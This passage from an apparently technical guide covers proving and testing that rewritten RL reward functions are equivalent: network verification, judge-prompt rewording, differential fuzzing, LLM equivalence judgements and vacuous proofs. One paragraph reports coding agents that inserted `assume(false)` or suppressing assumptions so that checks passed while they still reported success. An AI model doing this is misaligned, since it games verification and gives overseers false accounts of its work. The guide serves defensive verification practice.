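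Later methods make use of the similarity between the two networks. Differential verification tracks the difference between them from layer to layer, which can give tighter bounds than calculating a range for each output separately and subtracting the ranges. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* gives an example that compares a network with its exact copy. Subtracting the ranges shows only that the difference between their outputs is between −1 and 1. With differential verification, the difference starts at 0 and stays there, which proves that the outputs are equal.

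Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use this approach in VeryDiff, a tool presented in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. They compared networks with pruned copies, which have some weights removed. On a set of networks that recognize handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved approximate equivalence in 352 cases, while the best general-purpose verifier tested did so in 175. These proofs covered only small changes to particular images. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks in which polynomials replace functions such as ReLU.

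For classifiers, Teuber and colleagues also propose a standard that could suit pass/fail rewards. The new network must output the same class as the original whenever the original's confidence is above a threshold, such as 90%. The outputs may differ on borderline cases. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 claims of this kind, while the general-purpose verifier proved 18.

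All these networks are far smaller than current reward models. The standard collision-avoidance networks, another common test for such tools, have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes reward models with 350 million and 7 billion parameters, roughly 26,000 and 500,000 times as many. Better hardware alone is unlikely to close this gap. Deciding approximate equivalence is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Language models also multiply computed values and use exponentials, which makes them harder to analyse than ReLU networks of the same size.

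No published method appears to prove that two reward models of this size agree on all answers. This also applies to quantized models, which store numbers with fewer bits to save time. According to the guide, production systems use 8-bit reward models during training. Switching to one replaces the network, though it might look like a performance setting. Even changing how an 8-bit model converts numbers to integers can affect its predictions. When Kasa and colleagues calculated the conversion factor from each batch instead of fixing it in advance, 4 of 192 labels from one kind of classifier changed.

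### Proving the rest of a mixed reward

When the network changes, a proof can still cover the ordinary code. The proof assumes that the old network's score, y₁, and the new one's, y₂, differ by at most ε. If the reward is 2y − cost and both versions compute the same cost, a solver can prove that the rewards differ by at most 2ε.

The rest of the reward code can magnify the difference between the two scores. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 10 when the score is above 0.8. With ε = 0.01, the solver may return y₁ = 0.805 and y₂ = 0.795, for which the old version adds the bonus and the new one doesn't. An engineer would then know to look closely at answers that score near 0.8.

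| What changes | What a proof can cover | What needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| only the code around the network | exact equality, if the network's inputs and batches are identical | whether repeated runs give identical scores |
| batch shape or hardware | the code around the network | how far the scores move |
| implementation, with the same weights | the surrounding code and some operations inside the network | the remaining kernels and the rounding |
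| the weights | how a given difference in scores affects the reward | how large that difference is |

For a large network, ε has to be estimated by running both networks on a sample of answers. The networks may differ by more on answers outside the sample, so the claim about the whole reward remains conditional on ε. The comparison should include individual scores as well as overall accuracy, because a reward function that uses the score directly passes any change in it on to the agent. Kasa and colleagues found that labels often stayed the same while the probabilities behind them changed.

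## Reward terms written in natural language

Many teams use a language model as a judge, with a prompt that describes what to look for in the answers it scores. When someone rewords that prompt, a solver cannot prove that the new text means the same as the old. It can still prove that the surrounding code computes the same reward from a given score.

The text often takes the form of a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to turn a rubric into a number. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and ordinary code combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the weights, and returns a single score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for the explicit kind. Let sᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the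 weight, which is negative for something the answer should avoid. Then

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. This formula is code, so a solver can compare two versions of it. With implicit aggregation, the formula exists only inside the judge.

Sometimes very little of the reward depends on a judge. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, every scorer is a deterministic program except the one that assesses refusals.

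The meaning of reward code also depends on policy documents and comments. If the judge reads a policy document, editing the document changes the prompt. A comment such as `# distance in metres` normally has no effect on the reward, so a proof doesn't cover it. But if someone wrongly changes the comment to "kilometres", the next engineer may adjust the code to match.

### Why a solver can't compare two wordings

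As with other networks, an uninterpreted function can stand for the judge. Its inputs are a criterion and an answer, and each distinct text gets its own symbol. In this example the original multiplies each of three integer scores by 3, and the rewrite adds the scores first and multiplies once:

```python
from z3 import DeclareSort, Consts, Function, IntSort, Solver

Text = DeclareSort("Text")
correct, sourced, too_long, concise, answer = Consts(
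    "correct sourced too_long concise answer", Text)
judge = Function("judge", Text, Text, IntSort())

def compare(rubric_1, rubric_2):
    a = [judge(c, answer) for c in rubric_1]
    b = [judge(c, answer) for c in rubric_2]
    s = Solver()
    s.add(3*a[0] + 3*a[1] + 3*a[2] != 3 * (b[0] + b[1] + b[2]))
    return s.check()

old = [correct, sourced, too_long]
new = [correct, sourced, concise]
print(compare(old, old))   # unsat
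print(compare(old, new))   # sat
```

The first result proves that moving the common weight out of the sum doesn't change the reward for any judge that returns integers, as long as the judge gives equal scores for equal inputs. The second result is less useful. The solver would return `sat` for any edit to a criterion, even an extra space, because the encoding doesn't represent what the texts mean.

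To do better, the solver would need a formal semantics for both texts, and English has none. One could define two prompts as equivalent if the judge gives every answer the same score under both. This definition is precise, but proving that two prompts meet it means analysing a language model on all possible answers, which no current method can do.

### From "too long" to "concise"

Suppose a rubric contains the line "penalise answers that are too long", and someone changes it to "prefer concise answers". To compare the two, an engineer first has to choose a formula for each. A reasonable choice for the original is a reward of −1 for answers over 200 words and 0 otherwise, although the text doesn't mention 200. The new line has at least three readings:

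- **Limit:** −1 for answers over 200 words.
- **Length:** −1 for every 200 words, in proportion, so shorter is always better.
- **Padding:** −1 if more than a third of the words add nothing.

| Answer | Original | Limit | Length | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words, no padding | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 60 words, 45 of them padding | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 300 words, no padding | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
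| 400 words, 250 of them padding | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The solver returns `unsat` under the first reading and `sat` under the third, perhaps with the short but padded answer in the second row as a counterexample. Both results are correct for their formulas, but the engineer determined the result by choosing the formulas. The third reading also needs a count of padding words, which no simple program can compute, so the variable for that count is still partly vague. "Prefer" could also mean only that the shorter of two equally good answers should win. In that case, the reward depends on a pair of answers, and the two versions don't take the same inputs.

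### What a proof can still cover

If a term's wording stays the same, a proof can cover the prompt the code sends, how it parses the judge's reply, and how it combines the scores.

The original and rewritten code must produce byte-identical prompts after filling in the template, because even text that looks irrelevant can affect the judge. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added details such as version numbers to a written safety policy. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, although some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The order of the criteria also matters if they share a prompt, but if each has its own call and the code combines the scores explicitly, reordering integer scores is provably harmless.

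Parsing the reply is ordinary string processing. If the judge writes "8/10", the parser returns 8 if it takes the first number and 10 if it takes the last. The proof should also cover replies that the parser can't read. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, one judge often returned malformed output after a policy rewrite. After subtracting variation between runs, its rate of changed verdicts was 7.6% among readable replies and 26.6% if every unreadable reply counted as a change. Giving unreadable replies a reward of 0 instead of asking the judge again could therefore change many rewards.

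A rewrite can also introduce errors in the combining formula. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and −1, and the rewrite divides by the sum of all weights instead of the sum of the positive ones. An answer that meets only the first criterion then gets 3/4 instead of 3/5. Three yes-or-no verdicts give only eight cases, so checking that both versions agree on all of them is a full proof of equivalence. If the weights are fractions, the rounding problems of floating-point sums apply here too.

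Rewording a criterion can change its influence even if the weights stay the same. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good answers from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. Criteria with equal weights then contribute unequally. If new wording makes the judge give scores from 4 to 6 where it used to give 0 to 10, that criterion has much less effect on training, even though no number in the code has changed.

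### How much rewording moves the scores

A judge can give different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer after a rewording may not be due to the rewording. To account for this, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges each of 880 items under two wordings and also repeated identical prompts. They then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the repeated prompts from its agreement across wordings. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

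| Task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 percentage points |
| decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

These averages exclude judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. Once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two losses were clearly above the 2-point threshold they had set for a meaningful effect. Judges also varied widely. Llama 3 8B repeated all its coherence ratings when the prompt stayed the same, but changed a third of them when the wording changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only about 6 points on that task.

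Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions require the same judgement, so part of the loss may come from real differences in meaning. Weng and colleagues required three annotators to agree that each rewritten policy preserved six properties, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it allows. The judges then labelled records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe.

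For four small models, the rewrites changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on three of them, up to 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Restructuring the sentences had a larger effect on the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4%. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than between identical runs, so its changes may be noise. Weng and colleagues still call the model fragile because 31% of its changes came from equivalent rewrites of clear cases.

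The same experiment included a deliberate switch from a strict policy to a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. In the paper's own figures, real changes had a much larger effect than cosmetic ones, although the paper describes the judges' reactions to the two as comparable in strength.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues report a far larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They tested five wordings of each prompt on five models, for 825 combinations of model, task and wording. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Across wordings, it was 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the averages in the main table come to 0.40. Ten people who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

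Loose paraphrases probably explain part of this. In the paper's example, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Annotators rated the equivalence of the prompt pairs at 76 out of 100 on average, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording as well as Weng and colleagues' do.

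The effect of paraphrasing a judge's prompt depends on the judge, the task and the care taken with the paraphrase. It can be close to zero, but nobody can tell this from reading the two prompts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) holds that full paraphrases "effectively constitute a new measurement instrument" and need a separate evaluation. The same rule makes sense for rewards, because an edit to the prompt changes the reward function even if it was only meant to tidy the text.

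### Translating the text into formulas

One proposed remedy is to translate both texts into formal properties and use a solver to compare them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for translating what users want into checkable specifications, which can range from a few tests to complete logical descriptions. Translating an ambiguous request into a formula requires choosing one meaning. In the paper's example, "remove duplicates" applied to the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4.

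A solver can help reveal when a reward term's wording is ambiguous. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each text into SMT-LIB ten times, then used Z3 to group the logically equivalent translations. If most translations fall into one group, the model interprets the text consistently. Translations of "prefer concise answers" might fall into several groups, and a counterexample that separates two of them would show the engineer what is unclear.

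The main objection is that this requires trusting the translation instead of the reworded text. Hou and colleagues' small model, trained on translations selected in this way, produced a formula equivalent to the reference on its first attempt for only 44% of the problems in a logic benchmark. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either, because a model can make the same mistake ten times. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a text into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. They treat agreement between the two formulas as evidence of a faithful translation. But if the first step turns "concise" into "at most 200 words", the later steps can preserve that limit, and the two formulas will agree despite the error.

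Lahiri concedes that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. It's easier to ask about examples than about formulas, so he recommends showing users cases where the possible readings differ. In a study with 15 developers, a tool that did this raised the share of correct assessments of generated code from 40% to 84%. The engineer could ask the rubric's author whether the padded 60-word answer should lose a point.

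If the author answers enough such questions, the formula can replace the sentence in the reward function, and a solver can then check whether later refactorings are equivalent. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) partly takes this approach for contract review. It converts a company's policy into logical rules and small questions about the document. A language model answers the questions, and a program applies the rules. A solver could therefore check whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original, but not whether a reworded question is, because rewording a question changes the language model's prompt.

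### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

In training for coding agents, the task description is usually text and the reward comes from tests, so the two can disagree. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every test or rubric only approximates what people want, because they often can't state their intent fully until a counterexample exposes a gap. The team built a model-based judge to check whether a task description is clear and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, the judge's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 91 to 95 for clarity and 75 to 81 for whether the tests matched. Removing the tasks it flagged improved training results on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same. This is evidence that unclear or mismatched tasks harm training, but the verdicts come from a model and can be wrong.

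*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) goes further and proves that a task description and its tests conflict. One agent translates the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both translations. On 349 coding tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system proved up to 51.1% of the conflicts, depending on the model, and detected up to 72.8%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a conflict in 6% of the uncorrupted tasks.

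The proofs apply to the translations, and Biyani and Dvijotham state that the proofs don't establish whether the translations are faithful. In a manual check of 60 formalizations behind proved conflicts, 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. Of 99 wrong verdicts they examined, 69% arose in the step that connects the two translations, and none in Lean's proof checking. The system also can't certify agreement, because it doesn't prove its "no conflict" verdicts.

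Translation worked much better when the text was precise. On 187 small programming problems with human-written specifications, 96.3% of the generated specifications were provably equivalent to the human ones. But 51 of the 349 corrupted tests concerned behaviour that the description never mentions, so the correct verdict for those tests is "inconclusive". "Prefer concise answers" is closer to those 51 cases, because it doesn't specify what reward a short but padded answer should get.

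## Testing, fuzzing and model judgement when no proof is available

When a reward function depends on a large network, a compiled library or a simulator, a solver may be unable to analyse it. An engineer can still run both versions on the same inputs and compare the rewards. This can reveal a difference but can't prove equivalence, and the chance of finding a difference depends on which inputs the engineer tries. Asking a language model whether the versions are equivalent is easier, but the model usually answers without running the code.

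### Differential fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Differential fuzzing runs two programs on each input and, if the only question is whether they differ, stops at the first mismatch:

```python
import random

def fuzz(original, rewrite, draw, n=2000):
    for _ in range(n):
        x = draw()
        if original(*x) != rewrite(*x):
            return x      # counterexample
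    return None           # no difference found
```

The function `draw` generates one set of inputs that satisfies the precondition. A more complete version would treat exceptions as outputs and reset any random seed or stored value before each call.

If `draw` picks random distances and speeds and sets `collided` to true half the time, this code exposes the faulty rewrite from the running example within a few draws, because the rewrite differs from the original on almost any collision. Inputs recorded from a trained agent would be more realistic but possibly less useful. An agent that drives well rarely collides, so the faulty rewrite could agree with the original on every recorded step.

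### How often refactorings by language models change behaviour

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* applies this method to 364 Python programs from three sets of coding problems (164 from HumanEval, 100 from MBPP and 100 from APPS). Six models rewrote each program twice, once to make it faster and once to simplify it, which gave 4,368 refactorings. The researchers excluded those that timed out or didn't compile and analysed the remaining 3,538. They ran single functions on 2,000 inputs and whole programs on 1,000. GPT-4 inferred the rules for valid inputs, and people checked them.

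| Model | Refactorings that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Codestral (22B) | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 (15B) | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama (13B) | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 (32B) | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

Of the refactorings, 933 (26%) changed behaviour. The rate was 32% for APPS, which contains whole programs, 25% for MBPP and 22% for HumanEval. Simplification and optimization both had a rate of about 26%, but GPT-4o made fewer mistakes when simplifying than when optimizing on all three datasets, and Olmo-3 made more.

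Of the 933 faulty refactorings, 202 (about 22%) passed all of the dataset's own tests. Having more tests didn't help much. APPS has 21 tests per problem on average and MBPP has three, but about 22% of the faulty refactorings passed in each.

The true error rates are probably higher, because fuzzing can miss differences and the 830 excluded refactorings include some that don't compile. But the models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

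There is little evidence about newer models. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models refactor 150 Java files from open-source projects. Existing tests gave a clear result for only 65 of the 1,455 complete refactorings, and five of those failed (8%). With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%, and the tests may have missed some errors.

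The paper also classifies 94% of the refactorings as high-risk. This label is weak evidence about behaviour, because the criteria are structural, such as five or more changes to a file's dependencies, and 50 of the 60 refactorings that passed their tests were in the high-risk group. No published study seems to have fuzzed refactorings by models of this generation, so their error rate on the same measure is unknown.

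### The chance of missing a difference

Take the earlier rewrite of `speed <= 10` as `speed < 10`, and suppose the fuzzer picks whole-number speeds from 0 to 9,999 at random. The two versions differ on one speed in 10,000, so the chance that 2,000 independent draws all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If two versions of a reward function differ on a fraction p of the fuzzer's inputs, finding a difference with 95% probability takes about 3/p independent draws. If they differ on one input in 10,000, for example, it takes about 30,000 draws. If 2,000 independent draws reveal no difference, p is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

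That limit applies to the fuzzer's inputs, not to those seen in training. An agent that gets more reward for driving faster may learn to drive at exactly 10, the highest speed the original permits. The two versions would then disagree on most steps, even though they differ on only 0.01% of the fuzzer's inputs.

Boundary values make such differences much easier to find. The code contains the threshold 10, so the fuzzer can spend half its draws on 9, 10 and 11:

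```python
def uniform():
    return (random.randrange(10_000),)

def near_threshold():
    if random.random() < 0.5:
        return (random.choice([9, 10, 11]),)
    return uniform()
```

Each draw now has about a one in six chance of being 10, and the chance of missing it in 50 draws is about 1 in 9,000. Other values worth testing are zero, empty lists, the largest allowed values and, for floats, NaN and infinity. Typical values are worth testing too. The earlier loop and Python 3.12's `sum` gave different rewards for ten parts worth 0.1 each, but random fractions almost never add up to a total so close to the threshold.

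Some boundaries depend on several inputs. If a vehicle must stay at least two steps of travel from its target, the constraint is `dist >= 2 * speed`, and a rewrite with `>` differs only when `dist` is exactly twice `speed`. Random pairs of numbers up to 9,999 meet that condition once in 20,000 draws, and a list of special values for each input doesn't help much. A solver given the equation `dist == 2 * speed` returns a matching pair immediately. It can also produce one input for each path through the code, which is how CrossHair finds its test values. This works even if the rest of the function calls a network, because the solver needs only the branch condition. The engineer then runs both complete functions on the resulting inputs.

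Many fuzzers are coverage-guided: they keep and modify inputs that reach new parts of the code. This helps them test rarely used branches, but even full coverage can miss a difference between two functions. For example, the speeds 5 and 50 trigger both outcomes of `speed <= 10` and of `speed < 10`, but the two conditions differ only at 10.

Writing `draw` can take a lot of work when inputs have a complicated structure. In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026), who also conducted the refactoring study, have a language model write it. Their tool tests the generator on 100 random byte sequences and returns any errors to the model for repair. It then runs a coverage-guided fuzzer until it has tried 1,000 different inputs or a minute has passed.

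The tool was tested on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, with the results of existing test suites as the reference. It detected every pair that differed when one program was a copy of the other with a single edit, and 92% of the pairs that differed when the second program was a separately written solution. Its inputs covered 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs on average, so some differences went undetected despite high coverage.

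The tool compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a change in what a reward function stores for the next step. It also accepts a generator only if the original runs without errors on the trial inputs. This makes the search less likely to try inputs that crash the original, such as the zero distance that raised a `ZeroDivisionError` in the earlier bonus function.

### Fuzzing the verifiers used in training

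Random inputs are a poor test of a program that grades written answers, because both versions will reject nearly all of them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, starts instead with tasks whose solutions are known and alters the answers in specific ways, recording whether each altered answer is still correct. Ray then compares a deliberately faulty verifier with a stricter one on the same answers:

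| Verifier | Typical errors | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics | reads the answer from the wrong place, ignores contradictions, allows too wide a tolerance | 83% |
| tool calls (structured commands to other software) | checks that the required fields exist but not what they contain | 87% |
| code | runs too few tests, or checks something other than the returned value | 56% |

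The stricter versions accepted none of these wrong answers. The percentages show that a short, plausible mistake can affect a large share of near-miss answers, but not how common such mistakes are in practice, because Ray planted them. In a small optimization experiment, a search guided by the faulty mathematics verifier reached an average reward of 0.97, but the stricter version accepted only 15% of the final answers. When the stricter verifier guided the search, the average reward and the share of accepted answers were both 0.76.

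Ray also ran three existing open-source validators on some of the altered answers. One mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so this is as much a difference in format requirements as a bug. A second checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, while the first could read 90.

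The third validator, for tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong answers because it couldn't parse any of them. Two versions of a grader can likewise agree because every generated answer fails at the parser, in which case the fuzzer never tests the rest of the code. A fuzzing report should therefore state how many answers got past the parser and how many each version accepted.

Ray recommends fuzzing a verifier before training starts, inspecting the answers that one variant of it accepts and another rejects, adding checks for them, and testing again with new kinds of alterations. A refactoring already provides two variants, and any answer they score differently disproves equivalence, whichever one is right. Ray also warns that a stricter verifier isn't always better, because it may reject correct answers in unusual formats.

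### Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, in Python, C, x86-64 assembly and CUDA, a language for GPU code. The C pairs were made by using compiler analysis to remove either code that has no effect or code that affects the result. A compiler produced the CUDA pairs by rearranging loops and memory use. The assembly pairs come from an optimizer that proved its rewrites correct. The Python pairs are programming-contest submissions, some with renamed variables.

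The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, classified 78% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The best scores on C and CUDA were only 69% and 62%. Models tended to classify heavily restructured programs as non-equivalent. On CUDA, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. Wrongly rejecting a rewrite is safer than wrongly approving one, but this bias isn't dependable. When the researchers removed a command that synchronizes parallel threads from an equivalent CUDA pair, o3-mini still classified the programs as equivalent.

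*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* introduces CETBench, which applies up to five small edits to pairs of contest programs. Each type of edit has a harmless version and a breaking one. For example, the harmless version of one edit reverses an `if` condition and swaps its branches, while the breaking version reverses the condition but leaves the branches in place. The pairs most like a refactoring start as two identical programs:

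| Model | Breaking edits detected | Harmless edits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 30.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% |

The newer models are better at detecting breaking edits, but GPT-5.1 still misses 7% of them. It also recognizes only a little over half of the unedited pairs in which two different programs correctly solve the same problem.

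Scores have since risen further on short programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun et al., 2026) applied up to five edits to 418 introductory Python programs and tested five models on 4,500 of the resulting pairs. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of pairs correctly when told to reason step by step, and 88% without that instruction. But a model can judge a pair correctly without finding the cause. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7% of pairs correctly but identified the responsible edit in only 54.4% of the non-equivalent ones.

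These high scores also depend on how the benchmark labels its pairs. SCRBench and CETBench both count an edit as breaking only if at least one existing test fails. They therefore leave out edits that change behaviour but pass every test, where an engineer most needs a second check. The breaking edits in SCRBench are also fairly crude, such as swapping plus and minus signs. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance on human-written programs in C++, Java and Python.

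Dristi and Dwyer's comparison shows a similar drop. Three language models detected 95–100% of the differing pairs when the two programs were a single edit apart. When the programs were written separately, Kimi K2.5 detected 82%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75% and Qwen 2.5 Coder 51%, while the fuzzer detected 92%.

### What a model's verdict can replace

On real changes to code, a model's opinion can be more accurate than a short series of tests. Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *SemaDiff*, collected 183 commits from Java projects that contained refactoring, and labelled by hand which ones also changed behaviour. Their tool has a language model write tests for the changed code and runs them on both versions. They compared it with asking GPT-5 directly, without running anything:

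| | Generated tests | GPT-5's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour changes detected, out of 95 | 53 | 87 |
| false alarms | 0 | 16 |
| "behaviour preserved" verdicts that were correct | about 69% | 90% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tests, because the researchers counted any added functionality as a change, even making a private method public. Even so, the last row matters most for approving a rewrite. One in ten of the commits that GPT-5 classified as safe had changed behaviour, as had almost a third of those that passed the generated tests.

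A model still has blind spots when it writes the tests. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) finds that model-written tests are more sensitive to how much a program's text changes than to how much its behaviour changes. They often miss small edits that alter behaviour, such as replacing `<=` with `<`.

A model can replace part of the search for a difference by proposing an input on which two reward functions differ. Running both functions on that input shows whether their outputs actually differ. This check is necessary because many proposed inputs are wrong. When Dristi and Dwyer asked models for counterexamples to the equivalence of pairs of separately written programs, 86% of Kimi's inputs produced different outputs, compared with only 11% of Qwen's.

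A model's verdict of "equivalent" can't be confirmed by running an input, so it can't replace a proof or a fuzzing run unless the model also supplies a proof that a proof assistant accepts. Without such a proof, the verdict is still useful for deciding which rewrites to examine first.

Models can also suggest boundary values or write the `draw` function. A bad boundary value wastes one comparison. A `draw` function that never produces a collision is worse, because the faulty rewrite would pass however long the fuzzer ran. Counting how often each branch runs would reveal this mistake.

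## Judging a claim that two reward functions are equivalent

Suppose a reviewer receives a rewritten reward function with the message "equivalence proved". This could mean that a solver returned `unsat` for all inputs, or only that a search found no difference in 15 runs. The reviewer should ask for the tool's actual output and then for answers to six questions:

| Question | Answer for the running example | What a missing answer could hide |
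|---|---|---|
| Which relation? | equal return values, and no exceptions in either version | a rewrite that always crashes, which some tools accept |
| Which precondition? | `dist >= 0` and `speed >= 0` | a simulator that sends negative distances |
| Which bound? | none, because neither version has a loop | a difference that first appears at step 51 |
| Which number model? | unlimited integers, as in Python | a speed of 10.5, or a 32-bit overflow |
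| Which stubs? | none | a change inside a method that a stub replaced |
| Which code and library versions? | the commit of both files, and the Python and Z3 versions | an edit made after the check, or a new `sum` |

The relation comes first because it affects what else the reviewer needs to know. For example, if the claim is only that both versions have the same optimal policies, the reviewer also needs the discount and the states in which episodes end. For the last question, the checking script can print a hash of each file, which the reviewer can compare with the hashes of the files that training will use.

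Some assumptions are so common that people forget to list them. Rose and Bansal (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation*, compare C functions with compiled machine code and assume the machine has enough stack space, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. A similar assumption can fail in Python, which allows only about 1,000 nested calls by default. If a rewrite turns a loop over a trajectory into recursion, an induction proof can succeed even though the rewrite raises a `RecursionError` on a trajectory of 2,000 steps.

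### Proofs that cover no inputs

Suppose the precondition requires a speed above 10 and below 5. No speed meets both conditions, so the solver can't find a counterexample for any pair of functions, even if one always returns 0 and the other always returns 1:

```python
from z3 import Int, IntVal, Solver

speed = Int("speed")
s = Solver()
s.add(speed > 10, speed < 5)     # precondition
print(s.check())                 # unsat: no input satisfies it

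s.add(IntVal(0) != IntVal(1))    # the outputs differ
print(s.check())                 # unsat: "equivalent"
```

Such a proof is called vacuous. The first call to `check` guards against this by testing the precondition alone, and it should return `sat`. Alive2 also makes this query first, and Lopes and colleagues explain that bugs or limitations in the encoding can make a precondition impossible to satisfy.

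Real contradictions are harder to see. One engineer might limit `dist` to at most 5, thinking in metres, while another requires at least 100, thinking in centimetres. A loop bound can also create a contradiction. If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps and the check unrolls the loops 100 times, the condition that excludes longer runs excludes every episode.

A coding agent under pressure to make a check pass may also add a contradiction. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that one model learned to write `assume(false)`, which makes a verifier accept anything. Another agent added an assumption that suppressed failing checks and still reported success.

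A precondition can also be satisfiable but exclude every input that reaches the changed code. If it requires `collided` to be false, the solver returns `unsat` even for the faulty rewrite. To detect this, the reviewer can check whether the precondition allows both outcomes of every condition in the code. The running example has three conditions, so this takes six short queries, each of which should return `sat`.

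### The parts that a proof takes on trust

A proof's trusted base is everything that has to be correct for the result to be reliable. It includes the program or person that translates the code into logic, the model of what the programming language does, and the solver. Alive2's trusted base is about 23,000 lines of its own C++ code, Z3, and the part of LLVM that reads the input. For a handwritten Z3 query, it is Z3 and the engineer's understanding of Python.

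For reward code, the most likely source of a false proof is the translation into SMT formulas, because someone writes a new one for each function. Solvers also have bugs. If a solver wrongly returns `sat`, running both functions on its counterexample exposes the error, but a wrong `unsat` gives no input to test.

Researchers have found more soundness bugs by fuzzing, in addition to the six that the Alive2 project ran into. *Once4All* (2025) reports three in Z3 and one in cvc5, another widely used solver. Three of the Z3 bugs it reports, which may not be soundness bugs, had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

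Philipp gives an example that is easy to check by hand. The query describes a set B that contains 0, has no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 returned `unsat` with its default settings. With certain other settings, it also returned `unsat` for solvable integer problems that involve division. The Z3 developers closed all three of Philipp's reports within three days, two with a fix.

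Commercial equivalence checkers have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Equifuzz, which tests the checkers that chip designers rely on before approving a design. It generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. If a checker wrongly reports a difference, its counterexample often contains the wrong value it expects. The researchers then ask the checker to prove that the design produces this value, and in several cases it returned a false proof. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

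These findings matter less for simple reward code. The running example uses neither finite sets nor unusual solver settings, and Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are dangerous in practice. A simple precaution is to export the query with `s.to_smt2()` and run it in a second solver. This guards against a bug in one solver, but not against a mistake in translating the code into a formula, since both solvers would receive the same wrong formula.

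### Certificates that another program can check

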